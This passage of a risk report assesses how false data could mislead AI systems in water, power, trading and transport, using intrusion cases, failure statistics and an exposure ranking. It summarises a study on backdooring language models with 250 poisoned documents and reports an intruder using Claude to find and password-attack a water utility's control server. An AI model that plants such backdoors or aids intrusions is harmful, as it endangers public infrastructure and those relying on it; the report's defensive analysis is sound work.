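None of the experiments described so far sent false data through a full set of barriers at a working plant. CISA recommends testing AI in stages, first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in normal operation. A useful test would include the plant's real safety devices and usual operators, and measure how many bad commands get past all of them.

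Even a small test could reveal whether barriers fail together. If one bad command in ten gets through, 50 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success, since the chance of none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only one in 1,000 gets through, the same test would have a 95% chance of producing none. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

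The testers should know the plant well and adapt their false data to each barrier, because random errors would make the protection look better than it is. They could test safely at a research facility, or at a working plant by sending the false data to a copy of the controller whose commands can't reach the equipment. Testing a copy wouldn't show how the pumps and pipes would respond, so full-scale trials on isolated equipment would still be needed. Each EU country must set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for trying out AI, by 2 August 2027, and these sandboxes could host some of the trials.

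Operators could test their fallback separately by switching off the AI without warning staff, at a time when a mistake would do little harm. They would need to record how long staff took to notice, take control and return the plant to a safe state, then compare that with how long a bad command would take to cause damage.

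## Whether attackers would choose this method

An attacker who wants to empty a town's water tower could take over the controller beside the pumps, log in as an operator and use the plant's own software, or feed the AI model data tailored to deceive it. Attackers will probably choose the third method only if it is easier than the other two or gives them something the others can't.

### Three routes compared

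The entries below are rough judgements. Those for tailored data are the least certain, because they rest mainly on simulations and laboratory tests.

| | Seize an exposed controller | Steal an operator's login | Feed tailored data to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A controller that anyone can reach over the internet | A working password and a way to log in remotely | An outside feed or open surroundings, or else a position inside the network |
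| Knowledge | Little for a shutdown, much more for a subtle change | Enough to use the plant's screens | How the model responds and which readings look normal |
| Cost | Low, because one method works at many sites | Low to moderate | Probably high for the first target |
| Reliability | High on unprotected devices | High after login, but strong passwords can prevent it | Uncertain, and different for each model and site |
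| Chance of detection | High, unless the attacker also hides the effects | Moderate, because the login may look normal | Possibly low, because the result may look like an ordinary error |

The access needed varies most for tailored data. An attacker usually has to break into a utility's network to falsify readings on it, and may then be able to send commands directly. Falsifying a price feed, a supplier's email or a road sign may not require a break-in. Widespread interference with satellite navigation shows that people send false signals when it is easy.

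Attackers also differ in how much they want to avoid detection. Tailored data can make an attack look like an accident, which is no use to a group that wants publicity but would suit someone who wanted to do harm for weeks without anyone looking for a culprit.

### Intrusions from 2023 to 2026

| Case | Way in | Effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, November 2023 | Controller exposed to the internet | Staff took manual control and supply continued | None reported |
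| Muleshoe, January 2024 | Remote login to control software | A water tank overflowed | None reported |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign, from March 2026 | Exposed controllers | False displays, disabled alarms and some disruption | None reported |
| Minnesota, July 2026 | Remotely accessible control equipment | One plant stopped and other sites switched to manual control | None reported |
| Monterrey, reported in May 2026 | Office network, then password guessing | The attempt to reach the control systems failed | Attacker's tool |
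| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Exposed or poorly protected controllers | Reconnaissance and preparation | Attacker's tool |

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, intruders reached one at a station that maintains water pressure for nearby townships. They displayed an anti-Israel message on its screen. The attack was part of a campaign by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies count at least 75 compromised devices in that campaign.

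In Muleshoe, Texas, the tank overflowed for at least half an hour before staff disconnected the control software and ran the system by hand. The US Treasury later sanctioned two members of a pro-Russian group that had claimed responsibility. The intruders in both towns could already control the equipment, so they did not need false data.

Many other utilities are open to similar attacks. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, and many have so few staff that they rely on remote connections to monitor distant pumps and tanks.

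### The Minnesota attacks

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers reached control equipment at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Braham's water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use less water. Plymouth had communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but kept them running manually.

Braham's staff restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. Nobody lost water, because the city's water tower normally holds about two days' supply. The figure of 30 includes places where little happened. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, the state counted a system as affected if investigators found malicious activity, even if service continued.

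The attackers seem to have tailored their attack very little. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that they came in through two internet ports, "so anyone who was on those ports got hit."

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported similar attacks since 27 July. The intruders locked operators out by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. Pressure loss can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices, and that some of the exposed connections were cellular modems that suppliers or staff had installed without documenting them.

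Sources disagree about who was responsible. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert names an attacker. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cites officials who said intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely attacker. CBS News reported that investigators had reached no firm conclusion and were also considering whether someone had posed as Iranian. By November, US officials and security experts believed Iranian hackers were responsible, according to NPR's report on hacked commercial ships (2026).

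### False displays and disabled alarms

The advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers describes a different set of intrusions, which began by March 2026. The seven agencies attribute these to Iran with more confidence. The intruders copied the programs from exposed controllers, altered or deleted parts of them, and changed the data on operators' screens. The altered programs disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe with no warning to operators. At one site, the intruders left the normal control program in place but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

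Similar attacks may have continued. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, described tampering with safety programs at American water and British energy sites on 30 November.

This campaign is the closest case in the table to an attack with malicious data, but the false displays misled people. The intruders also controlled the equipment already and used false data to hide what they were doing, much like the attacker in the fluoride simulations. A learned model that took its readings from the same falsified source could have been misled too, but the advisory doesn't indicate whether any site had one.

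The campaign also supports the case for independent safety layers. The intruders were able to disable the alarms and shutdowns because these were part of programs they could change. A mechanical float in a water tower would have kept working.

Attackers have caused expensive damage in other industries by controlling equipment directly. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* reports that attackers remotely raised the temperature of hundreds of refrigerators in European grocery shops, in some cases to 49°C. The Times of Israel's *US said investigating Iran as prime suspect in fresh cyberattacks on ships* reports that the French government blamed Iran for an attack on supermarket freezers in France, and cites an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars in damage.

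### AI as the attacker's tool

In the Monterrey case, an unknown intruder used AI to break into Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. One victim was the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After breaking into the utility's office network in January, they used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to explore it. Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the control systems and marked it as a valuable target. It then compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

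In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Rahul Powar, who runs the security firm Red Sift, says AI tools lower "the barrier to entry almost to zero". The Monterrey attempt only partly supports him. Claude found the industrial target within hours and wrote tools much faster than a person could have, but a password still stopped the attack. Dragos concludes that current models make industrial equipment easier for intruders to find but do not give them new ways to attack it.

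In the Siemens case, attackers used AI at a later stage. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA and three other US agencies describe attackers who searched the internet for exposed controllers and used AI to write scripts disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change the controllers' data and programs. The targets included controller models built for safety functions.

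The agencies think the attackers were probably testing their methods and preparing for later disruption. They report no specific damage and name no country or group. Infosecurity Magazine says there is likely a link to the suspected Iranian attacks on water systems, but the agencies don't claim this in their advisory.

In both cases, AI helped attackers use the ordinary routes more quickly. Neither account describes an attacker deceiving a utility's AI.

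### No confirmed deception of a learned model in these cases

No account of these intrusions reports that an attacker caused physical harm by manipulating the input to a learned model. The cases are mostly American and mostly concern water, so they can't rule out such harm elsewhere. But the attackers, who had very different skills and aims, disrupted infrastructure or tried to without needing this method.

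This supports the view that ordinary intrusion is the greater danger today. It is weaker evidence about what attackers would do where AI controls equipment, because perhaps few of the affected utilities had a model that could be fed malicious data. Sites where an attacker could have used any of the three routes would provide a better comparison.

### Why attackers might change routes

Attackers may lose their easiest route, which is through controllers connected to the internet. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin testified that past Iranian attacks were localised and their targets poorly protected, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The agencies' main advice is to disconnect these controllers, and utilities that follow it will stop many of the attacks described here.

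A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection it might take to change an attacker's choice. Suppose an attack on an exposed controller takes five days of work and succeeds half the time, so each success takes 10 days on average. Suppose an attack with tailored data takes 60 days and succeeds a quarter of the time, so each success takes 240 days on average. If only effort mattered, the attacker would switch to tailored data once better protection had cut the success rate against controllers from 50% to about 2%.

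AI would change that threshold only if it helped more with one route than the other. If it made both kinds of attack ten times faster, the threshold would still be about 2%. If it cut only the tailored-data work, from 60 days to six, attackers would switch to tailored data once the success rate against controllers fell to about 21%. In the Monterrey and Siemens cases, AI sped up the ordinary routes, so these cases are not yet evidence of a shift towards data.

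Better protection would also make some false data harder to send, because a utility that closes its network to outsiders protects its sensor readings as well as its controllers. Attackers would then have more reason to use data that comes from outside the network, such as weather forecasts, market prices and documents that an AI agent reads. They could still harm a utility that secures its controllers but doesn't check this outside data.

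Some attackers are already collecting information that would help with either ordinary sabotage or an attack using tailored data. The control programs that the Iranian-affiliated group copied describe how equipment responds to its inputs. The Siemens scripts could read live data, from which an attacker might learn what normal readings look like.

### What incident reports leave out

Investigators might not recognise this kind of attack, so the lack of confirmed cases may not mean that none has happened. In Minnesota, operators knew that something was wrong because they lost control of their equipment. But if a false forecast caused a model to schedule pumps badly, there would be no changed password or strange program to find, and staff might blame the model, the forecaster or a faulty sensor.

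Suppose that attackers deceived ten infrastructure models in a year, that investigators recognised one attack in five, and that half of those became public. Each attack would have a 10% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none did would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a year without a public case would be unsurprising. But one could explain the lack of evidence for almost any imagined attack the same way, so this reasoning justifies keeping better records but not assuming that hidden cases exist.

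The reports that US agencies request are unlikely to reveal such cases. CISA asks victims for the time and place, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the type of equipment and a contact, and the advisories on Siemens controllers and Iranian-affiliated attackers list the same items. In their notice, the FBI and EPA ask for controllers' model and serial numbers and any unusual network addresses. None of these lists includes whether the site used AI or whether its data was false. A victim could mention false data under "type of activity", but only if they already suspected it.

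Four more questions would help to settle the matter:

- Did a learned model inform, recommend or make any decision that affected the equipment?
- What data did the model receive, and did independent measurements agree with it?
- What did the model recommend or command, and did the equipment carry it out?
- If investigators run the same version of the model again with corrected data, does it make a safe decision?

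Answering the last question can show that false data caused the harm, but not that anyone falsified it on purpose. A broken sensor would give the same result, so investigators would also need to find out how the error got into the data. To answer any of these questions, they would need operators to have kept the model's inputs and outputs and a copy of each version used, because the final commands alone aren't enough to reconstruct the decision.

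Operators would also need to report serious AI failures that they believe were accidents, because a system that collects only suspected attacks would miss the most successful ones. Regulators could examine a random sample of the apparent accidents in detail to estimate how many were deliberate.

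## How harm could spread across countries

The experiments on water data suggested that false data tailored to one site will probably fail at the next, and that data general enough to use at many sites will fail more often at each. An attacker who wants to cause harm in many countries would have to overcome this trade-off.

Harm could spread across countries in four ways. Many sites might run the same model, so malicious data designed for that model could work at all of them. Damage at one site might spread through physical connections such as power lines. Traders and their software in many countries might react to the same false news. Software might also reduce the work of tailoring malicious data enough for an attacker to repeat it for each site.

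### One hundred sites and one flaw

Suppose that 100 waterworks in different countries each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that the failures are independent. On average, one fails each year. If C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites out of 100, the chance that exactly k of them fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000000076, so the chance that ten or more sites fail in the same year is about one in 13 million.

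Now suppose that all 100 sites run the same supplier's model, and each year there is a 1% chance that some false input triggers a flaw in it at all of them at once. The average is still one failure a year, but these are common-cause failures, so they come 100 at a time.

| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Chance that 10 or more fail in a year | Chance that all 100 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
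| 100 independent flaws | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero |
| One flaw shared by all | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Four suppliers with 25 sites each, one flaw per supplier | 1 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared flaw, but local settings protect each site 95% of the time | 0.05 | 1 in 3,500 | Practically zero |

Using several suppliers makes failures more frequent but smaller. If 100 sites are split evenly among four suppliers, a failure at 25 of them is about four times as likely as a failure at all 100 would be with one supplier. Some sites would almost always still be working and could lend crews and spare parts, which matters a great deal in an emergency.

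Local settings help even more in this example. A waterworks might set its own limits on pump commands, or train the supplier's model on its own records, so that an input that misleads the model elsewhere has no effect there. However, the 95% figure is invented, and the last row assumes the settings protect each site independently. If most customers keep the supplier's default settings, their situation is much closer to the second row.

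A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety when sites share a flaw. If their flaws are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure each year, so regulators would soon notice the problem. A single shared flaw has an 82% chance of causing no failures for 20 years.

Suppliers' market shares can't show which row is closest to reality, because two customers of the same company can have different products, versions and settings. To estimate the risk, regulators would need the inventories proposed earlier, which would list models and versions.

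### The CrowdStrike outage

In the best-known recent common-cause failure, a routine update to CrowdStrike's security software made Windows computers around the world crash on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike regularly sends these updates, which contain new information about threats, to the software on its customers' computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between a type of update that could refer to 21 input values and software that supplied only 20. When an update used the 21st, the software tried to read a value that did not exist, and the computer crashed. The mismatch had been in the software since February, but earlier updates caused no trouble because none of them used the 21st value. CrowdStrike's tests missed the problem for the same reason.

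The CrowdStrike update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft estimated the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That was enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running the software were back online.

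The CrowdStrike outage resembles the danger from malicious data in two ways. CrowdStrike describes the update as configuration data, not program code, so data from a trusted source was enough to crash otherwise unrelated computers. The flaw also went unnoticed for months until an input triggered it, as a backdoor in a model would.

The CrowdStrike outage is an imperfect comparison, since nobody attacked the company and the update was separate from its AI. The same bad file crashes every computer that reads it in the same way, but a learned model's decision usually also depends on local readings. Unlike a crash, a bad pumping schedule may also go unnoticed at first. To cause a similar outage deliberately, an attacker would have to get false data into a supplier's delivery system, which usually means breaking into the supplier.

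CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates to small groups of computers first, and it lets customers decide when to install them. A staged release would probably have contained the July update, because the first group would have crashed. It would do less against a poisoned model, since a backdoor that waits for a trigger would pass through every stage without causing a problem.

### 250 poisoned documents

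Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker who poisoned that text could affect every organisation that uses the resulting model. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a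 trigger phrase and then gibberish.

With 250 such documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

The team found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also found it during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further for a particular purpose. In that test, the poisoned examples taught a model to answer harmful requests if the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

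These results matter because a backdoor could let an attacker target many sites without tailoring the false data to each one. The attacker alters the model in advance to respond to a chosen trigger in the data, so the same trigger could work wherever that model runs, whether in a control room in California or in Portugal.

The study is still a long way from an attack on infrastructure, for several reasons:

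- The predictive models closest to pumps and switches mostly learn from measurements, not from web pages. The result applies more directly to language models, such as the assistants that summarise outage reports.
- A summary that turned into gibberish would be a nuisance, but an operator would notice it. Souly and colleagues did not test anything as specific as leaving one urgent outage out of a summary, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents.
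- Developers train a model further before they release it. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive this, but further training on clean text weakened the language-switching one.
- The attacker would also have to get the trigger into the text that each operator's assistant reads.

In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training data, because developers choose what to include. The number of documents matters less, since an attacker who could be sure of getting one page in could simply make that page longer.

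The study therefore removes one reason to think large shared models are safe, which is that their volume of training data dilutes any poison. An attacker would still have to overcome the other obstacles. Operators can test for some poisoning by giving an assistant reports whose correct summaries are known, though this is unlikely to reveal a secret trigger.

### The Iberian blackout

An attacker may need to succeed at only one site if the damage spreads by itself. Electricity grids are the clearest example, because a disturbance can travel along power lines faster than anyone can react.

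The blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, according to the official *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) published by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. The panel had 49 members, and its two chairs came from grid operators that the blackout did not affect (ENTSO-E announcement, 2026).

The immediate problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. When the voltage in Spain rose too far, some generators disconnected automatically. They stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

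| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The blackout was complete at 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation, 32 seconds after the first event in the table. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, Power Peak Digest reports.

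The panel identified several causes, none of them an attack. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. Earlier that day, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid, but doing so also raised the voltage.

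Two of the usual protections did not help. Both countries automatically cut off some customers, but that step is meant for grids with too little power and could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Spain also had equipment that could lower the voltage, but staff had to connect it by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of it was connected, and the operators could not add the rest in the seconds they had. Manual control can still work in slower emergencies, such as at a waterworks where operators have hours to respond.

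The blackout shows that a local problem can cross a border without any shared software. In principle, false data could start a similar cascade by causing a learned controller to disconnect generation, but only if the grid was already close to its limits. Digital Substation reports that on the morning of the blackout, Spain's grid had passed the standard check of whether it could survive the loss of any one component. If the operators did not see the cascade coming, an outsider with less information would struggle to plan one, though they might cause one by luck.

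A small part of southern France lost power very briefly, but the lines between Spain and France disconnected, which kept the collapse from spreading farther north. The rest of Europe's grid was undisturbed. Disconnecting lines can't protect the area where the problem starts, but it makes a blackout of the whole continent much less likely. A blackout can't spread worldwide this way, because no power line joins Europe's grid to North America's.

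### False news and automated trading

Markets have no such physical gaps. A news report can reach traders on every continent within a second, and it doesn't have to be tailored to each of them. News, like satellite navigation, is an input that many systems share.

At 1:07 pm in New York on 23 April 2013, a hacker used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, according to KQED, which cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as fast once the news agency and the White House denied the report. *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*, in The Fiscal Times, reports that bonds, currencies and commodities also moved, and that the index ended the day 1.04% higher.

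Many people blamed computers. The South China Morning Post's *False tweet that Obama was injured raises social media doubts* contrasts the computers with a trader at the New York Stock Exchange who checked the story by phoning a client two blocks from the White House. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) quotes a media researcher who warned of unpredictable results when computers act on what spreads on Twitter before people can respond.

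However, computers could have contributed in two ways. Some trading programs read the news and may have sold shares because of the tweet. Others withdraw their offers to buy and sell when a market becomes unsettled, which makes prices fall further. A trader quoted in Carrier Management (2013) complained about these withdrawals. Because a program that only watches prices can worsen the effects of a false report without reading it, the size of the fall is weak evidence of how many programs reacted to the tweet itself.

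A newer case involved no attacker. On 7 April 2025, a false headline claimed that President Trump would pause most of his tariffs for 90 days. It apparently came from one person's misreading of an official's remark, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). An account on X with more than 850,000 followers repeated the headline, and analysts discussed it live on the television channel CNBC. Reuters then reported it, citing CNBC. Share prices swung by 8% in about 30 minutes, according to Axios. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports that market values swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes.

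A trading program that checked whether several outlets agreed might still have accepted the story, because they were all repeating the same mistake. Three safety barriers that rely on one sensor have the same weakness. A better check would test whether the sources had obtained the information separately, but that is hard to establish in a few seconds.

Financial regulators worry that AI could make such reactions more uniform. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that reliance on AI in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he was concerned about traders using a few models trained on overlapping data. Barr also said that even legitimate AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs. A false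 report that a bank was failing might be enough to start a run.

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that finance relies heavily on a few outside providers. The bank's researchers found that firms using the same AI technology can share its risks even if one uses it to score loans and another to detect fraud, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

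The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that watches for threats to the financial system, has raised similar concerns. In an August letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial institutions to make sure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). He also wrote that the risks from the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", as reported in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026).

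These warnings cover far more than false data. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, but their reasons included cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and disappointing profits, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about malicious inputs. A more relevant warning comes from International Monetary Fund staff. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues write in *AI-driven trading could lead to faster and more efficient markets* that AI could improve risk management but also make markets more vulnerable to manipulation.

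Exchanges can interrupt a panic by halting trading. In the United States, all share trading pauses when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% from the previous day's close. Neither false report triggered this halt, because the fall in 2013 was much too small and the false headline in 2025 made prices rise. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares that move too fast in either direction.

A halt gives people time to make a call like the one to the White House. It works well when someone can quickly disprove the false report, but it would help less if the report were harder to check, such as a claim that a bank had secret losses. Lasting harm would then depend on whether the false news caused something irreversible, because when prices recover within minutes, the losses fall mainly on people who sold at the bottom.

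### If tailoring became cheap

An attacker might not need a flaw shared by many sites if software could tailor false data to each one automatically. Suppose tailoring an attack to one site takes a person 60 days. Preparing attacks on 100 sites would take that person about 16 years. If AI cut the work to six days per site, a team of ten could prepare all 100 attacks in two months.

A workshop reported by Crichton and colleagues gives some support for this possibility. Participants expected AI to help attackers map complicated infrastructure networks and combine large amounts of information at low cost, and thought it could also help them work out which data flows to corrupt. But these were expectations, and the cases described earlier were more limited. In the AI-assisted intrusions, AI only sped up ordinary break-ins, and the attack that transferred between grid agents did so on a single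 simulated grid.

Calculating the false data was already fast in the tests on water data, so it is probably not the slowest step in an attack. AI can't work out a plant's normal readings without data from that plant. To attack 100 plants, an attacker would have to obtain data from each one, despite differences in their sensors, languages and network protections.

Crichton and colleagues found little overlap between the specialised uses of AI in different infrastructure sectors. A tool trained to mislead pump schedulers would be of little use against software that manages batteries. This variety makes it harder for operators to share defences, but it also makes attacks harder to reuse.

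Each extra site also adds a risk of discovery. Suppose preparing an attack has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then warns the other operators. The chance of preparing ten attacks unnoticed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 100 attacks, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Making attacks easier to tailor to each site doesn't change these odds unless it also makes the preparation harder to notice. The odds do depend on operators sharing what they find, including across borders. Crichton and colleagues report that the United States has well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but none for AI.

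Researchers could measure how quickly it is becoming easier to tailor attacks to individual sites. They could give a team with current AI tools access to one research facility, such as the SWaT treatment plant, and record how long it takes to develop a working attack. The team would then repeat the task at a facility with different equipment. If the second attack took nearly as long as the first, attackers would still have to start almost from scratch at each new site. If it took a tenth of the time, differences between sites would offer much less protection than they do now.

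## Which infrastructure is most exposed

Exposure varies as much within a sector as between sectors. An electricity company may use one model to provide demand forecasts to staff and another to charge and discharge batteries without human review. A single score for "energy" would average the two, so the comparison below covers individual systems.

### Six criteria

Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 on six criteria, and a higher score means more exposure.

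1. AI authority: 1 if AI only informs people or nobody has confirmed much use of it, 2 if it recommends or acts in a limited way, 3 if it acts without approval.
2. Outsiders' access to the input: 1 if an attacker must normally break into a network or device, 2 if some data comes from outside, 3 if almost anyone can supply false data.
3. Time for a person to intervene: 1 for hours or more, 2 for minutes, 3 for seconds or if nobody reviews the action.
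4. Independent safety layers: 1 if they are strong, 2 if they are partial, 3 if they are weak.
5. Severity of harm: 1 for delay or lost money, 2 for a few deaths or a local loss of service, 3 for many deaths or the loss of a service across a region.
6. Links to other systems or countries: 1 if the harm stays local, 2 if it can reach many sites or a whole fleet, 3 if it can easily cross borders.

A high score on one criterion isn't enough to make a system highly exposed, because an attack has to get past every obstacle. Suppose false data reaches one system's AI in 90% of attempts and changes its action in 90% of those cases, but the safety layers let through only 1% of the bad actions. The attack causes harm in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, of attempts. If the attacker has a 30% chance at each of the three steps at a second system, the attack causes harm there in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%,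 of attempts, more than three times as often.

The table therefore multiplies the six scores. A product above 120 counts as high, 50 to 120 as moderate, and below 50 as low. The scores and ratings are judgements made for this report about systems as operators use them today, and the cut-offs are arbitrary.

| System | Scores, in the order above | Rating | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
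| Automated vehicles | 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 216 | High | Anyone can alter a road sign, and the car reacts within seconds | Fair on deceived sensors, weak on harm |
| Automated trading | 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 162 | High | Programs act on public news before people can check it | Good on price swings, weak on AI's part in them |
| Flexible electricity demand and batteries | 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 | High | Software sends commands without approval, partly using outside prices and forecasts | Weak, from simulations and product descriptions |
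| Ships and aircraft | 1 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 | Moderate | False satellite signals are common, but crews still navigate | Good on false signals, none on AI |
| Transmission control rooms | 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 | Moderate | AI mostly advises, but a mistake could black out a region | Fair, mostly from simulations |
| Telecom networks | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 | Low | Little confirmed use of AI to run public networks | Very weak |
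| Hospitals and personal medical devices | 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16 | Low | False readings could kill, but an attacker must usually reach each device | Weak, since the known cases involve commands |
| Rail control | 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 12 | Low | Dispatchers decide, and separate signalling keeps trains apart | Weak, mostly from simulations |
| Water treatment | 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | Low | Little confirmed use of AI, and staff often have hours to respond | Good on intrusions, very weak on AI |
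| Traffic signals | 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 | Low | AI suggests timings, and a separate device prevents crossing greens | Fair, from simulated junctions |

The rating for ships and aircraft is the easiest to dispute. No learned model is known to have made a decision in the incidents described earlier, so anyone who counts only systems proven to use AI would rate them low. They score well above zero because their inputs are so open to false data that the danger would appear as soon as AI took over the steering.

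The score for water depends on how little AI its operators use, and the evidence on that is limited and becoming outdated. Before their 2024 workshop, Crichton and colleagues searched government reports and academic reviews and found no current or near-term use of AI in the operational or office technology of American water utilities. They note that their Environmental Protection Agency sources were dated, and the search would also miss any utility that has bought an AI product since.

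### Whether open inputs and fast action decide the ranking

Automated vehicles, trading programs and battery software all rank above control rooms and water plants. This fits the expectation that systems with open inputs and fast automatic action are the most exposed. But three of the six criteria measure those features, so the result is partly due to the method.

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them leaves all ten systems in the same order, except that some of them tie. Vehicles and trading get 15 points each, batteries and ships 14, control rooms 13, and water plants 9.

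A system's rank depends on how open its inputs are, how much control people keep, and how serious the likely harm is. Traffic signals rank last, even though some of their data comes from passing drivers, because engineers can reject the new timings and the likely harm is delay. Ships and aircraft have the most open inputs, but they rank below battery software because people still make the decisions.

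The main weakness of the ranking is that a scale from 1 to 3 gives very different harms similar scores. On this scale, a regional blackout is only one and a half times as bad as a fatal car crash. With all other scores unchanged, control rooms would overtake automated vehicles if a blackout counted as more than 4.5 times as bad as a crash, and many people would set the figure far higher. The other criteria have the same problem, since a road sign that anyone can reach may be thousands of times easier to falsify than a reading inside a control room. The ranking is therefore better evidence of which systems are easy to mislead than of where the total harm would be greatest.

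Small differences in the totals also mean little. If outsiders could supply some of the data a control room's AI relies on, its access score would rise from 1 to 2 and its total would double to 144, the same as batteries.

### How the order changes with the harm that matters most

Someone who cares mainly about likelihood can ignore severity and links and multiply the other four scores. Vehicles and trading then tie at 54, followed by batteries at 36 and ships and aircraft at 12. Every other system scores 8 or less.

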